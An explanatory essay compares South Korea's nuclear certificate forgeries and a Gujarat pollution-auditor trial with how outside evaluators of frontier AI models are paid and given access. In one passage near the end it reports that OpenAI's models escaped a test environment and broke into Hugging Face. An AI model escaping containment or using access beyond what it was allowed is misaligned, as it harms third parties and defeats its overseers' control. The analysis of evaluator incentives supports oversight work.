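# Forged nuclear certificates in South Korea and what they imply for a small market of AI auditors

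## What a safety certificate is for, and what went wrong in South Korea

In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that thousands of parts had entered South Korea's nuclear power plants on forged or falsified safety documents. Suppliers had made up quality certificates for fuses, switches and cooling fans. In a more serious case, revealed in May 2013, test reports had recorded failed tests of safety-related control cable as passes. The criminal inquiry that followed extended to a former head of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company that runs the country's reactors. The affair is relevant to any industry that relies on outside testers to vouch for safety. One such industry is frontier AI, which develops the most capable general-purpose AI models and is only now building its system of outside checks.

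### Why buyers trust a paper

A nuclear plant has far more parts than its owner could test. World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates* reports that the first batch of suspect Korean parts contained 7,682 components of some 230 kinds, worth about $782,500 in all, or roughly $100 each. No operator will hire a laboratory to test every $100 fuse, and many of the tests that matter, such as putting a cable through a simulated reactor accident, would leave the part unusable. So a laboratory tests samples, and the buyer receives the part with a document, which it trusts because it trusts the body that signed it. The regulator, one step further from the factory, mostly has to do the same.

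A document of this kind is an attestation, a signed statement by one party that a product, system or organisation meets a stated requirement. Its worth depends a good deal on who did the checking. In first-party checking, the maker checks its own work, like a used-car seller who assures you that the brakes are fine. In second-party checking, the buyer does it, perhaps with help from a friend who knows cars. In third-party checking, someone separate from both does it, such as an inspection garage with no stake in the sale. The term "third-party assessor" covers any such body, whether it tests cable or AI models. These bodies can differ in how independent they are in practice, since a garage that the seller picks and pays is still formally a third party.

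Assessors may carry out evaluations, audits or both. In AI, an evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that outsiders do not normally see. A model could do well in an evaluation while its developer failed an audit, for instance for breaking its own rules on who may use the model.

*Nuclear Procurement System*, a master's thesis at Seoul National University (Kim, 2015), describes the types of nuclear document that turned out to include forgeries in Korea. A quality verification document covers the design features of a part, with evidence such as a chemical analysis or a materials test. Commercial-grade dedication is a set of extra checks that lets a plant use an ordinary industrial part for a safety job. Operators need it because many suppliers have let their nuclear quality programmes lapse.

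An equipment qualification report shows that a part still works under accident conditions such as heat, steam, radiation or an earthquake. A test under normal conditions doesn't show this, just as pressing the button on a smoke alarm shows that the battery is good but not that the alarm will sound in a hot hallway full of smoke.

A false qualification report is so dangerous because normal operation never tests whether a part would survive an accident. Many bad parts cause noticeable problems in everyday use. In 2025, in a later and separate case, The Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit* reported that 718 fake bearings had reached four Korean plants, a figure a lawmaker obtained from KHNP's audit data. The fakes were discovered because equipment was running at abnormal temperatures. A cable that would fail only in a reactor accident produces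 no such symptom. It can stay in place for decades, with the report as the only evidence of whether it would work in an accident.

An attestation can be false in more than one way. In document forgery, someone other than the body named on a certificate makes it up or alters it. In result falsification, the assessor itself helps issue a false report. A phone call to the named laboratory may expose a forged certificate, but it won't help if the laboratory took part in the fraud.

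A part with a false certificate can still be sound. The World Nuclear Association's *Countering Counterfeit* points out that some frauds involve genuine equipment with a false test certificate. The buyer then doesn't know whether the part works. South Korea had to replace or retest a great deal of equipment to be sure its parts worked, and some of the equipment did prove to be bad.

### Who bought, who reviewed and who regulated

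The buyer, KHNP, owned and ran all 23 of the country's reactors at the time, so a supplier of nuclear parts in Korea had only one domestic plant operator to sell to. Power Magazine's *South Korea Shuts Two Reactors on Parts Documentation Scandal* describes KHNP as fully owned by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the national electricity company.

KEPCO Engineering and Construction, which designs the plants and also belongs to the KEPCO group, was responsible for reviewing the technical reports. The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013) does not name the company but reports that prosecutors indicted officials of the state-financed design company on charges of taking bribes from people at a testing company to accept substandard parts. *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024) names KEPCO itself as the reviewer of the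 cable report. The similar names may explain the difference. Either way, the buyer and the reviewer belonged to the same corporate group.

The regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), has overall responsibility for nuclear safety, according to *Republic of Korea*, a country profile by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) provides the NSSC with technical expertise and took part in the search for false documents. The industry ministry, known in 2012 as the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, is responsible for electricity policy and made the first public announcement of the forgeries.

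Kim describes how KHNP bought reactor parts. KHNP published a specification, and registered suppliers submitted bids. If at least two bids were below KHNP's own price estimate, the lowest won. The winner made the part and sent it to a certifier for testing. The certifier returned the result to the supplier, which delivered it to KHNP with the part. KHNP therefore received the evidence about the part from the company with the most to gain from a pass.

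Two checks should have made up for this. KHNP and the regulator were supposed to inspect the work on site during manufacture, and KHNP was supposed to examine both the goods and their documents on delivery, looking for signs of tampering in the documents. The people Kim interviewed at KHNP said that, for lack of staff, the quality teams checked only whether the required papers were there, which would not catch a well-made forgery.

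These interviews deserve some caution because they took place between June and August 2013, at the height of the scandal, when every party had a reason to blame staffing or somebody else. Still, the account fits the fact that forged certificates had been getting through since 2003.

Korean law already gave the NSSC the power to inspect operators, suppliers and certifiers, and Kim judges the legislation sound on paper. International guidance also gave the plant's operator prime responsibility for safety, which it could not pass on to a supplier. The industry had long known the danger of relying on suppliers' documents. Kim lists a 1990 recommendation by NUMARC, an American nuclear industry body, to put more weight on technical verification of the product and less on the supplier's paperwork.

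### From the first tip to the court sentences

The scandal came in two waves, and each began with a tip. World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reported that the second was said to be unrelated to the first.

- 21 September 2012: KHNP officials received an outside tip about illegal activity among parts suppliers, according to MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea's nuclear industry*. Hobbs and colleagues put an anonymous tip in April 2012 instead. The September date is the more exact of the two, and it fits well with a public announcement six weeks later.
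- 5 November 2012: The industry ministry announced that eight suppliers had forged some 60 certificates for parts delivered between 2003 and 2012. KHNP had reported the forgeries three days earlier.
- Turn of the year 2012–13: The NSSC raised the count of parts with false papers to 13,794, of which plants had actually used 6,494, as World Nuclear News' *South Korean units restart after probe* records.
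- April 2013: A second tip, also anonymous, led the authorities to examine the certificates for control cable.
- End of May 2013: The NSSC made the cable case public, and KHNP's president lost his post within days.
- October 2013: The government announced the indictment of 100 people, and its review of documents had by then turned up more than two thousand forgeries. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* mentions a former KHNP chief executive and a KEPCO vice president among those indicted. In the same month, according to World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* (2013), control cable at two reactors still under construction failed both flame tests and tests of its performance in an accident.
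- 2014: The KHNP inquiry ended. MIT Technology Review gives a total of 68 people sentenced.

Two reactors were idle from November 2012 until around the end of the year, and three more from the end of May 2013 until January 2014. South Korea struggled to meet demand for electricity in the summer of 2013.

The parts in the first wave were cheap and, according to KHNP and the ministry, not critical to safety. That may well be right, but it was also a convenient claim for the operator to make in November 2012. The cable, by contrast, is critical to safety because in an accident it carries signals between the control room and systems such as cooling. The October 2013 tests showed that cable from the same maker could not be relied on to do so.

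### The bodies that now assess AI

Frontier AI developers test their own models, which is first-party checking, and also turn to outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the outsiders' work. Some of the best known are non-profits such as METR, which probe models for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. Commercial firms have joined them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Governments, including Britain's, also evaluate AI. Test findings can inform a developer's decision on whether to release a model. Outside evaluation gained a more public role at the end of September 2026, when executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent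 external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and the document signalled no government regulation for now. The public therefore has to rely on outside assessors for much of the assurance that, in the nuclear industry, comes partly from a regulator with legal powers.

The Korean case shows the circumstances in which false certificates were written and went unnoticed for years. It is not evidence that anyone will forge an evaluation of a frontier AI model, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has. Which of those circumstances made the fraud possible, and which also hold for AI? The candidates include how assessors get work and get paid, how many bodies can do the testing, the personal and financial ties between assessors and clients, and the habit of accepting a report without repeating any of its tests.

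The comparison with nuclear certificates is limited because AI evaluation has few pass marks. A control cable passes if it works after a simulated accident, so a report that turns a fail into a pass is false. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports include or omit, and that test results often do not carry over to real use. An AI report could therefore badly mislead its readers without containing any forged numbers, because the assessor had no time to test something or agreed to leave it out.

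## How the Korean certificates were falsified

False documents reached South Korea's reactors by three routes, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another. Suppliers forged certificates in the names of bodies that had never issued them. A testing firm worked with its client, and with companies that should have stopped it, to turn failed cable tests into passes. Six state testing institutes certified parts without running all the required tests.

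Suppliers did most of the falsifying. According to Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020), after the scandal broke the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety found 2,114 test reports that material suppliers and equipment makers had falsified, and 62 false equipment qualification documents. The false qualification documents were more dangerous than the false test reports.

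### Forged papers for ordinary parts

Many of the fuses, fans and switches in a nuclear plant are ordinary industrial products, which engineers check through a process called commercial-grade dedication. The process aims for "reasonable assurance" about a part, according to a *Supplier registration application manual* for nuclear suppliers. Engineers first list the features the part needs to do its job. For a fuse, these might include the current at which it blows and how quickly it blows. They then confirm those features by testing samples, inspecting the factory, watching production or relying on a good record with earlier deliveries.

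The plant's operator can do this work itself or rely on outside bodies. World Nuclear News reported in 2012 that KHNP used twelve accreditation organisations around the world. The supplier was meant to obtain the part, get a certificate from one of these organisations and deliver the part with its certificate.

The forgers skipped the middle step and wrote the certificates themselves. Cho and Shim's *Application Status of Korean Equipment Qualification Accreditation Program* classifies the forged papers as quality verification documents, which cover a part's design features. Most carried the name of a single foreign body, which the ministry did not identify.

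The parts may often have been genuine. According to the ministry, 95% of them came from manufacturers in Europe and the United States, while seven of the eight suppliers were reportedly Korean. This suggests the suppliers were mostly reselling real foreign products and avoiding the cost and delay of certification. But even a genuine, well-made fuse can be wrong for a reactor, and nobody had checked whether these parts were suitable.

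Each of the 60 or so forged certificates covered about 128 parts on average. Most of the parts went into two reactors, Yonggwang 5 and 6, and the rest into three others. Deccan Herald's *Fake papers cleared N-plant parts in S Korea* soon reported nearly 1,000 more parts with fake certificates from two further firms. By the end of November 2012, the affair involved at least 8,601 parts and six reactors, according to WISE International (2013), a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

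The obvious check was to send each certificate, or a sample of them, to the organisation named on it and ask whether it was genuine. With only twelve organisations to contact, this would have taken little work. The sixty forgeries were spread over about ten years, so a small random sample could have missed them for a while. But after finding one forgery, KHNP would have known which supplier to look at and could easily have found that supplier's other fakes. The forgeries went on for a decade, which suggests that nobody was asking the organisations. KHNP's quality staff told Kim that they checked only whether the required papers were there.

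Lack of staff may not fully explain the falsification. KHNP acknowledged in 2012 that its own employees might have taken bribes and colluded with suppliers, WISE International reported, and Kim's thesis attributes the fraudulent documents to collusion. Green (2019), in *South Korea’s corrupt and dangerous nuclear industry*, repeats an account that a former sales manager at Hyosung Heavy Industries, a maker of reactor parts, gave to MIT Technology Review. He said rival suppliers would agree on who would win a KHNP contract, and the others would submit dummy bids with doctored papers. A KHNP procurement manager once called him, furious that a forgery in one of these bids was amateurish, and wanted him to redo it properly.

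This is one man's account, and it concerns a bid rather than a quality certificate. If it is true, at least one person at KHNP could recognise a forgery but did not want to stop it. Checking certificates with the issuing body will not prevent forgery if the person responsible for the checks is willing to accept forged documents.

This kind of forgery seems a minor concern for frontier AI, because there are few well-known evaluators and some publish their own findings. If a developer made up an approval from METR, METR would probably notice within a day.

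### How failed cable tests became passes

In an emergency, the control cable carries signals to valves that cool the nuclear fuel or keep radioactive material from escaping, according to SHINE's *S. Korea idles 2 nuke plants after cable tests faked*. Kim (2013) reported in The Korea Times that each affected reactor contained about 5 km of the cable.

The cable has to survive a loss-of-coolant accident. In such an accident a pipe breaks, and the water that should be cooling the reactor core escapes, much of it as steam. Cable inside the reactor building must then keep working in great heat and pressure. Laboratories imitate this in a test chamber. Lim, Song and colleagues, in *LOCA Test of Class 1E Cables Using Modified LOCA Profile*, describe a Korean facility that can reproduce the temperature, the pressure and the chemical spray of a large accident of this type. ("LOCA" stands for loss-of-coolant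 accident, and "Class 1E" is the label for safety-related electrical equipment.)

Cable sheaths are made of rubbery polymers, which can harden and crack after years of heat and radiation. Testers therefore heat and irradiate a sample before it goes into the chamber, so that it resembles a cable near the end of its working life. If they skip this step, the test only shows how a new cable performs.

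The fullest account of the JS Cable case comes from a 2020 article on the scandals by Philip Andrews-Speed, an academic at the National University of Singapore. The newsletter Nuclear Monitor opposes nuclear power, but its coverage of this case consists mostly of long quotations from him.

In 2004, according to Andrews-Speed, KHNP decided for the first time to buy such cable from a Korean maker instead of a foreign one. JS Cable bid, although it could not yet make cable to the required specification, and KHNP gave it the contract on condition that the cable met the standards. The nuclear advocate Will Davis, quoted by Green, wrote that JS Cable failed twice that year to get certification for nuclear parts and immediately afterwards made a sale worth 5.5 billion won (about $5 million).

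A buyer can reasonably order a product that does not exist yet if it is prepared to reject the product should it fail. By the time of the tests, KHNP may not have been prepared to do that, because it had committed itself to a domestic supplier and had reactors to finish. Nuclear Monitor's quotation gives 2017 as the year of first delivery, which must be a mistake, because the cable was in service by December 2011, according to Ozharovsky (2013), in *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling*.

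JS Cable then chose a tester, the Korean firm Saehan TEP. Saehan could not run the loss-of-coolant test itself, so it passed the job to a Canadian firm, RCM Technologies. Subcontracting is normal in testing and need not cause trouble, but here it put Saehan between the people who ran the test and the people who would read the report.

The Canadian firm tested six samples, and one passed. JS Cable sent six more, and two passed, but those two had not received their dose of radiation beforehand, so their passes did not count. At best, one sample in twelve had passed a valid test. The regulator's figure from May 2013, which Ozharovsky relays from the Associated Press, was nine failures in twelve loss-of-coolant tests. This matches the results above if the two invalid passes are counted as passes.

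Andrews-Speed writes that KHNP instructed KEPCO Engineering and Construction, the design company that reviewed such reports, to make the results acceptable. A buyer that took its own condition seriously would have cancelled the order or told JS Cable to improve the product. The design company instead agreed with Saehan and JS Cable to alter the Canadian reports to show that every sample met the standard.

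### One employee or four companies?

The first official account was much simpler, and by that account one dishonest employee could have committed the fraud. Lee Un-chul, the regulator's chairman, said in May 2013 that a Canadian institute had reported some failures and that an employee of the Korean institute had altered the result. World Nuclear News reported that the forged version was still presented as coming from the Canadian institute.

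Lee was speaking within days of the announcement, and what came out later counts against the idea of a lone culprit. Prosecutors indicted people at both the testing firm and the design company. *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*, Baek's article about a Supreme Court ruling on KHNP's claim for damages, describes collusion between JS Cable and domestic testing firms, including Saehan. Kim Yong-soo, a professor of nuclear engineering at Hanyang University, told The New York Times that the affair was "a deliberate fabrication by those who were supposed to safeguard the reliability of parts" (article reposted by The Himalayan Voice, 2013).

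KHNP's role is less clear. Andrews-Speed writes that the buyer gave the order. According to The New York Times, prosecutors charged that people at the testing company bribed officials at the design company to accept the substandard parts. Both accounts may be true, since a tester might well pay a reviewer to do what the buyer also wanted. But they suggest different weak points. If the tester corrupted the reviewer, a more honest or better supervised reviewer could have rejected the parts. If the order came from KHNP, the reviewer was under pressure from its biggest customer, which was also a sister company in the same corporate group, and honesty might have hurt it considerably.

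### The checks that should have caught the cable

The design company's review was meant to catch falsified certificates, but it failed because the reviewer took part in the falsification. Inspection on delivery could not catch the problem either, since a new cable looks the same whether or not it would survive exposure to steam after decades in a reactor.

The Canadian laboratory had reported the failures honestly, so anyone who asked it for its original results and compared them with the Korean report would have seen the difference. Readers of a test report should therefore ask who ran the test, since it may not have been the firm on the cover. In this case, someone outside the group of companies that wanted a pass had to ask, which in practice meant the regulator.

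The regulator was poorly placed to question the certificates. Hyung Lim Suh of Greenpeace East Asia told Ozharovsky that the NSSC did not "even have any data" about the institutions that certified equipment. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power and had a motive to make the regulator look bad, but Cho and Shim's account of the later reforms gives the complaint some support. South Korea did not start accrediting firms that run qualification tests until 2015. The programme's auditors check, among other things, whether a firm has suitable test facilities. Such an audit should have shown that Saehan could not run a loss-of-coolant test, and might have led someone to ask who was running it instead.

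Accounts differ on whether the law was also at fault. Kim thought it sound on paper, since it let the regulator inspect suppliers and certifiers. Andrews-Speed argues that until the nuclear safety act was amended in 2014, it did not cover safety standards for parts at all. Selling a substandard component was not illegal in itself, he writes, and policing the supply chain was left to KHNP. They may both be right, because a regulator can have the power to inspect a factory but no legal standard for the parts made there. Either way, KHNP was responsible for most of the checking, and in Andrews-Speed's account it was KHNP that wanted the failures hidden.

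An AI developer could create a similar gap without changing any numbers. If an outside evaluator sends its findings to the developer and the public sees only the developer's summary, readers could be misled even if the evaluator was as honest as the Canadian laboratory, unless somebody compared the summary with the findings. An evaluator that publishes its own report removes much of this risk.

### The cable at Shin Kori 3 and 4

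In October 2013, control cable for two unfinished reactors, Shin Kori 3 and 4, failed its tests. JS Cable had made this cable too, so this was a second test of the company's product, under public scrutiny. The ministry announced that an American company would supply the replacement and that the change would delay the two reactors by up to a year, World Nuclear News reported.

These results show that the false report on the cable covered up a real defect, and they do not depend on anyone's account of who said what. With the forged certificates of 2012, by contrast, one could still argue that the fuses were fine and only the paperwork was bad.

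The delay is less clear evidence of the harm. KHNP claimed large losses from the delay, but Baek reports that the courts would not attribute them to the cable. Defects in other parts turned up even after the recabling and also held up construction.

### Passes without the required tests

By 2014 South Korea had seen two waves of scandal, and one might expect its testers to have been on their best behaviour. In June of that year the energy ministry published the results of a two-month audit of six state-designated testing institutes. The auditors concluded that all six had issued quality certificates without adequate testing. Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants* lists them:

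- Korea Testing Laboratory
- Korea Testing & Research Institute
- Korea Testing Certification
- Korea Conformity Laboratories
- Korea Apparel Testing & Research Institute
- FITI Testing & Research Institute

These were established public institutions, unlike obscure private firms such as Saehan. One was an apparel institute, which suggests that certifying reactor parts was a sideline for some of them.

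Reports differ on how many certificates were forged. A Korea Times article quoted by Green reports 39 from 24 companies, while Eco-Business reports seven, for five kinds of part from four suppliers. The smaller figure is probably the nuclear share of a wider total, since Eco-Business ties it to parts in nuclear plants. However, the Korea Times article treats the whole matter as nuclear. The ministry conceded that the seven certificates were for parts directly related to reactor safety, but said plants could replace the parts without shutting down.

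It is also unclear whether the institutes were negligent or dishonest. According to the Korea Times, they failed to notice the suppliers' fabrications because they skipped a required round of double testing, which would be negligence. According to Eco-Business, the ministry said that they skipped the double testing and fabricated the results, which would make at least some of it the same offence as Saehan's, a false report made with the assessor's help. Perhaps both happened, at different institutes or for different parts. In both accounts, the institutes certified parts without doing all of the required testing.

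It is hard for a buyer to catch a genuine certificate for a test that nobody ran. The issuing body will confirm it, and there may be no failed result on file in Canada to contradict it. The part may even be good. To find the problem, someone has to visit the institute and ask for what a real test leaves behind, such as raw measurements, machine logs and leftover samples.

Double testing was supposed to be the safeguard, and it would presumably have exposed many of the suppliers' fabrications. It failed because the institutes could skip it without anyone noticing. Once the ministry sent auditors, it discovered this in only two months, so the problem was not especially well hidden. The institutes' official status may have contributed, if buyers took it as a reason not to check.

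Sometimes nobody read the paperwork closely. The former Hyosung manager whom Green quotes oversaw the delivery of 11 load centre transformers, which control the flow of power to key emergency functions, to the Hanul plant in May 2014. He discovered that their safety licences had not been renewed, which anyone could have seen from the dates on them, but the transformers went into two reactors anyway.

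## Why an assessor paid by its client may certify falsely

JS Cable picked the firm that tested its cable. Assessors in many industries work on similar terms, known as the auditee-pays model, in which the company under assessment chooses its assessor and pays the bill. That company usually wants a pass and can take its business elsewhere if it doesn't get one. An assessor may well report honestly under these terms, but it can lose money by doing so.

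### The sums behind a false pass

A simple inequality describes the choice. For an assessor that cares only about money, a false pass pays when

b > p(S + R)

Here b is the gain from pleasing the client, including any future contracts, and p is the chance of exposure. If exposed, the assessor faces a penalty S and loses future business R.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory would lose contracts worth $300,000 in profit if it failed a client's cable. If someone exposed a false pass, the laboratory would pay a $1 million fine and lose $2 million of future business. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying is 5% of $3 million, or $150,000, which is less than the $300,000 it would lose by failing the cable. With a 20% chance, the expected cost is $600,000, and the laboratory would make more money by telling the truth. Lying and telling the truth are equally profitable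 when the chance of exposure is 10%.

With a 5% chance of exposure, doubling the fine to $2 million would raise the expected cost of lying only to $200,000, and lying would still pay. Doubling the chance of exposure would do more, because it doubles both the expected fine and the expected loss of business. One could also reduce b. If the client has no say in who assesses it, the laboratory gains little by pleasing the client, and even a small chance of exposure may keep the laboratory honest.

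A laboratory's first false pass adds the most to its risk, because it can lose its business only once. If each false pass has a 5% chance of exposure, the first adds five percentage points to the chance that at least one is exposed. After 20, that chance is 64%, and a 21st adds less than two points. Unless the penalty grows with the number of false passes, a laboratory that has started issuing them has little reason to stop.

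The Korean cable case illustrates each term. The $5 million sale was JS Cable's gain rather than the tester's, but it suggests how much a pass was worth to the client. The testing firm, Saehan, stood to gain its fee and the hope of more nuclear work. All such work in Korea depended on KHNP, so a tester known for failing parts that KHNP wanted would have found little of it.

The chance of exposure must have looked small. The cable's weakness would have shown only in an accident, and according to Andrews-Speed, the buyer itself wanted the failures hidden. Even investigators looking for forgeries could not always tell true reports from false ones. KINS listed 3,408 test reports as "unidentified", in addition to those it found to be falsified. Green writes that this was presumably because nobody could establish whether they were genuine.

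Some of the penalties turned out to be heavy. The 68 people sentenced received 253 years in prison in total, an average of just under four years each. But that total includes sentences for bribery at the top of KHNP as well as for false certificates, and a sentence deters only people who expect it when they sign. Suppliers also lost business, though some lost far more than others. JS Cable was in liquidation by early 2014. The government had promised to bar any supplier that falsified documents from bidding for ten years, but KHNP barred other suppliers for only six months, according to a New York Times report that Green quotes. KHNP still needed parts, which may explain its leniency.

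All this fits the inequality, but it doesn't prove that payment by the client caused the fraud. Suppliers chose the testers throughout the Korean system, so there were no testers hired on other terms to compare them with. An experiment in India provided that comparison.

### A trial with auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its licence.

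Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost the auditor around 40,000. Some auditors were therefore evidently skipping measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe working with the regulator to test a different system.

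They studied all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 in the old system.

Under the new rules, a plant had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then did independent back-checks on 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

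Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system. For particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 41% within it. Some 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. This bunching is suspicious because an auditor who makes up a number will naturally choose one that passes without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

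The new rules cut these false passes by about 80% but did not end them. Still, 39% of the particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so the whole improvement probably didn't come from better auditors being drawn to the better-paid work. The psychologist Max Bazerman and others have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial even if they try. Some of the bias in Gujarat may have been unconscious in this way, but if so, it still responded quickly to a change in incentives.

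Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings ordinarily vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator used its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly against plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely high readings under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

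The same project also tested a more obvious remedy, more government inspections. Retired staff of the regulator increased visits to some plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, found no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

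### Which part of the reform worked?

The audit reform changed every term of the inequality except perhaps the formal penalty. Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain by pleasing a plant, back-checks raised the chance of exposure, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

But every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the trial cannot cleanly separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks. It does not show that central payment alone would have been enough, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones, whoever paid. If nobody checked the auditors' work, a plant could pay its auditor secretly. And if back-checks were the only change, auditors who hoped to be hired again would still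 benefit from a reputation for leniency.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus came in. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers had not randomised it and something else could have changed between the two years. Back-checks also seem to have had an effect of their own, though this is more tentative. When the colleges began to check plants in the old system too, audit firms that had recently had a client checked reported more accurately at those plants, perhaps because they now realised that checks could happen there.

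The results convinced Gujarat's regulator, which adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped to fund the trial. The trial's two years may have been too short to show whether the gains would last, because auditors and back-checkers could start colluding later.

The measurements in the trial were also fairly easy to repeat. A second team can return to a chimney ten days later with the same equipment. A simulated reactor accident is much harder to repeat, and repeating an AI evaluation may be impossible if the developer has changed the model or withdrawn access to it. In such cases it will be harder to raise the chance of catching a false report, so it matters more to reduce what an assessor gains by pleasing its client.

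### Industry money and the Korean regulator

An industry can fund its regulator without controlling it. In August 2013 The New York Times reported a claim by opponents of nuclear power that KINS, the Korean regulator's technical institute, got 60% of its annual budget from KHNP. Green repeats the figure as evidence that the industry had captured the regulator, but it should be treated as the opponents' claim, not as established.

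The claim is plausible, but even if it is exactly right, it does not show that KHNP had much leverage over KINS. Charges on the nuclear industry pay for safety regulation in France too. KHNP's leverage depended on whether it could have cut the money after an unwelcome finding. It had little if the law fixed the charge, but a lot if the two bodies negotiated it each year. KINS did go on to find more than two thousand false reports in KHNP's supply chain, a result likely to displease KHNP. But it found them after the scandal had broken, when missing them again would have been worse for KINS than annoying KHNP.

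### Who pays for AI evaluations

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund AI assessors, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). METR relies on philanthropy. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months (CNBC, 2026), compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

That month OpenAI also brought in two METR employees and a contractor to review a serious incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR said that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the review. It therefore had no fee to lose, and it had so much money from other sources that it didn't need one.

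Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer to the auditee-pays model. Anthropic is directly paying for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. It said it did this because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Faculty has the usual reason to want its client to be satisfied, since Anthropic both chose the evaluators and pays for them, though nothing suggests that they will be dishonest.

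Assessors can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of how well AI models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It has the advantage that its investors are not the party under assessment. But they will expect the company to grow, and if AI developers are among its customers, it may find it harder to upset one.

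An assessor may also stand to lose more than the fee for an evaluation. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. If Andersen had fallen out with Enron, it would have risked losing both sums. A consulting firm that evaluates AI models could face the same problem if it also hopes to sell the developer other services.

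Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report to publish has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" An AI evaluator with that worry could, without inventing a result, describe a troubling finding mildly or spend its limited time on tests that the model was likely to pass. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it had done so on purpose, and it may not have broken any law. With both the chance of exposure and the penalty near zero, even a small gain could be enough to persuade the evaluator to do this.

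### Access to a model can work like payment

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's models, and before a model's release only the developer can grant it. Without that access, the evaluator can no longer produce the findings that attract donors, staff and public attention. So b should include both fees and future access.

Brundage and colleagues write that, as of January 2026, AI developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have a strong influence on the terms, so an assessor may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise its access to the next model. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, both non-profit evaluators, so they know this pressure at first hand but also have an interest in better terms.

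Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two state laws on AI auditors, has heard the same from evaluators. She told Jefferson Public Radio that they say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is second-hand, does not name the evaluators, and supports her case for regulation, but it is what one would expect given the terms on which evaluators work.

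Developers also control how much access an evaluator gets. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before its launch, and sometimes only days before. Developers may also limit the number of queries or withhold the model's written reasoning. So a developer could reward a friendly evaluator with earlier or fuller access, and the favour would not appear in either party's accounts.

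Pooled funding would replace the fee, but the developer would still decide which evaluators get access. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily can stop inviting a strict one. Gujarat's reform had the advantage that the law required an audit, so a plant that disliked its assigned auditor could not lawfully refuse to be audited. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit in a given year.

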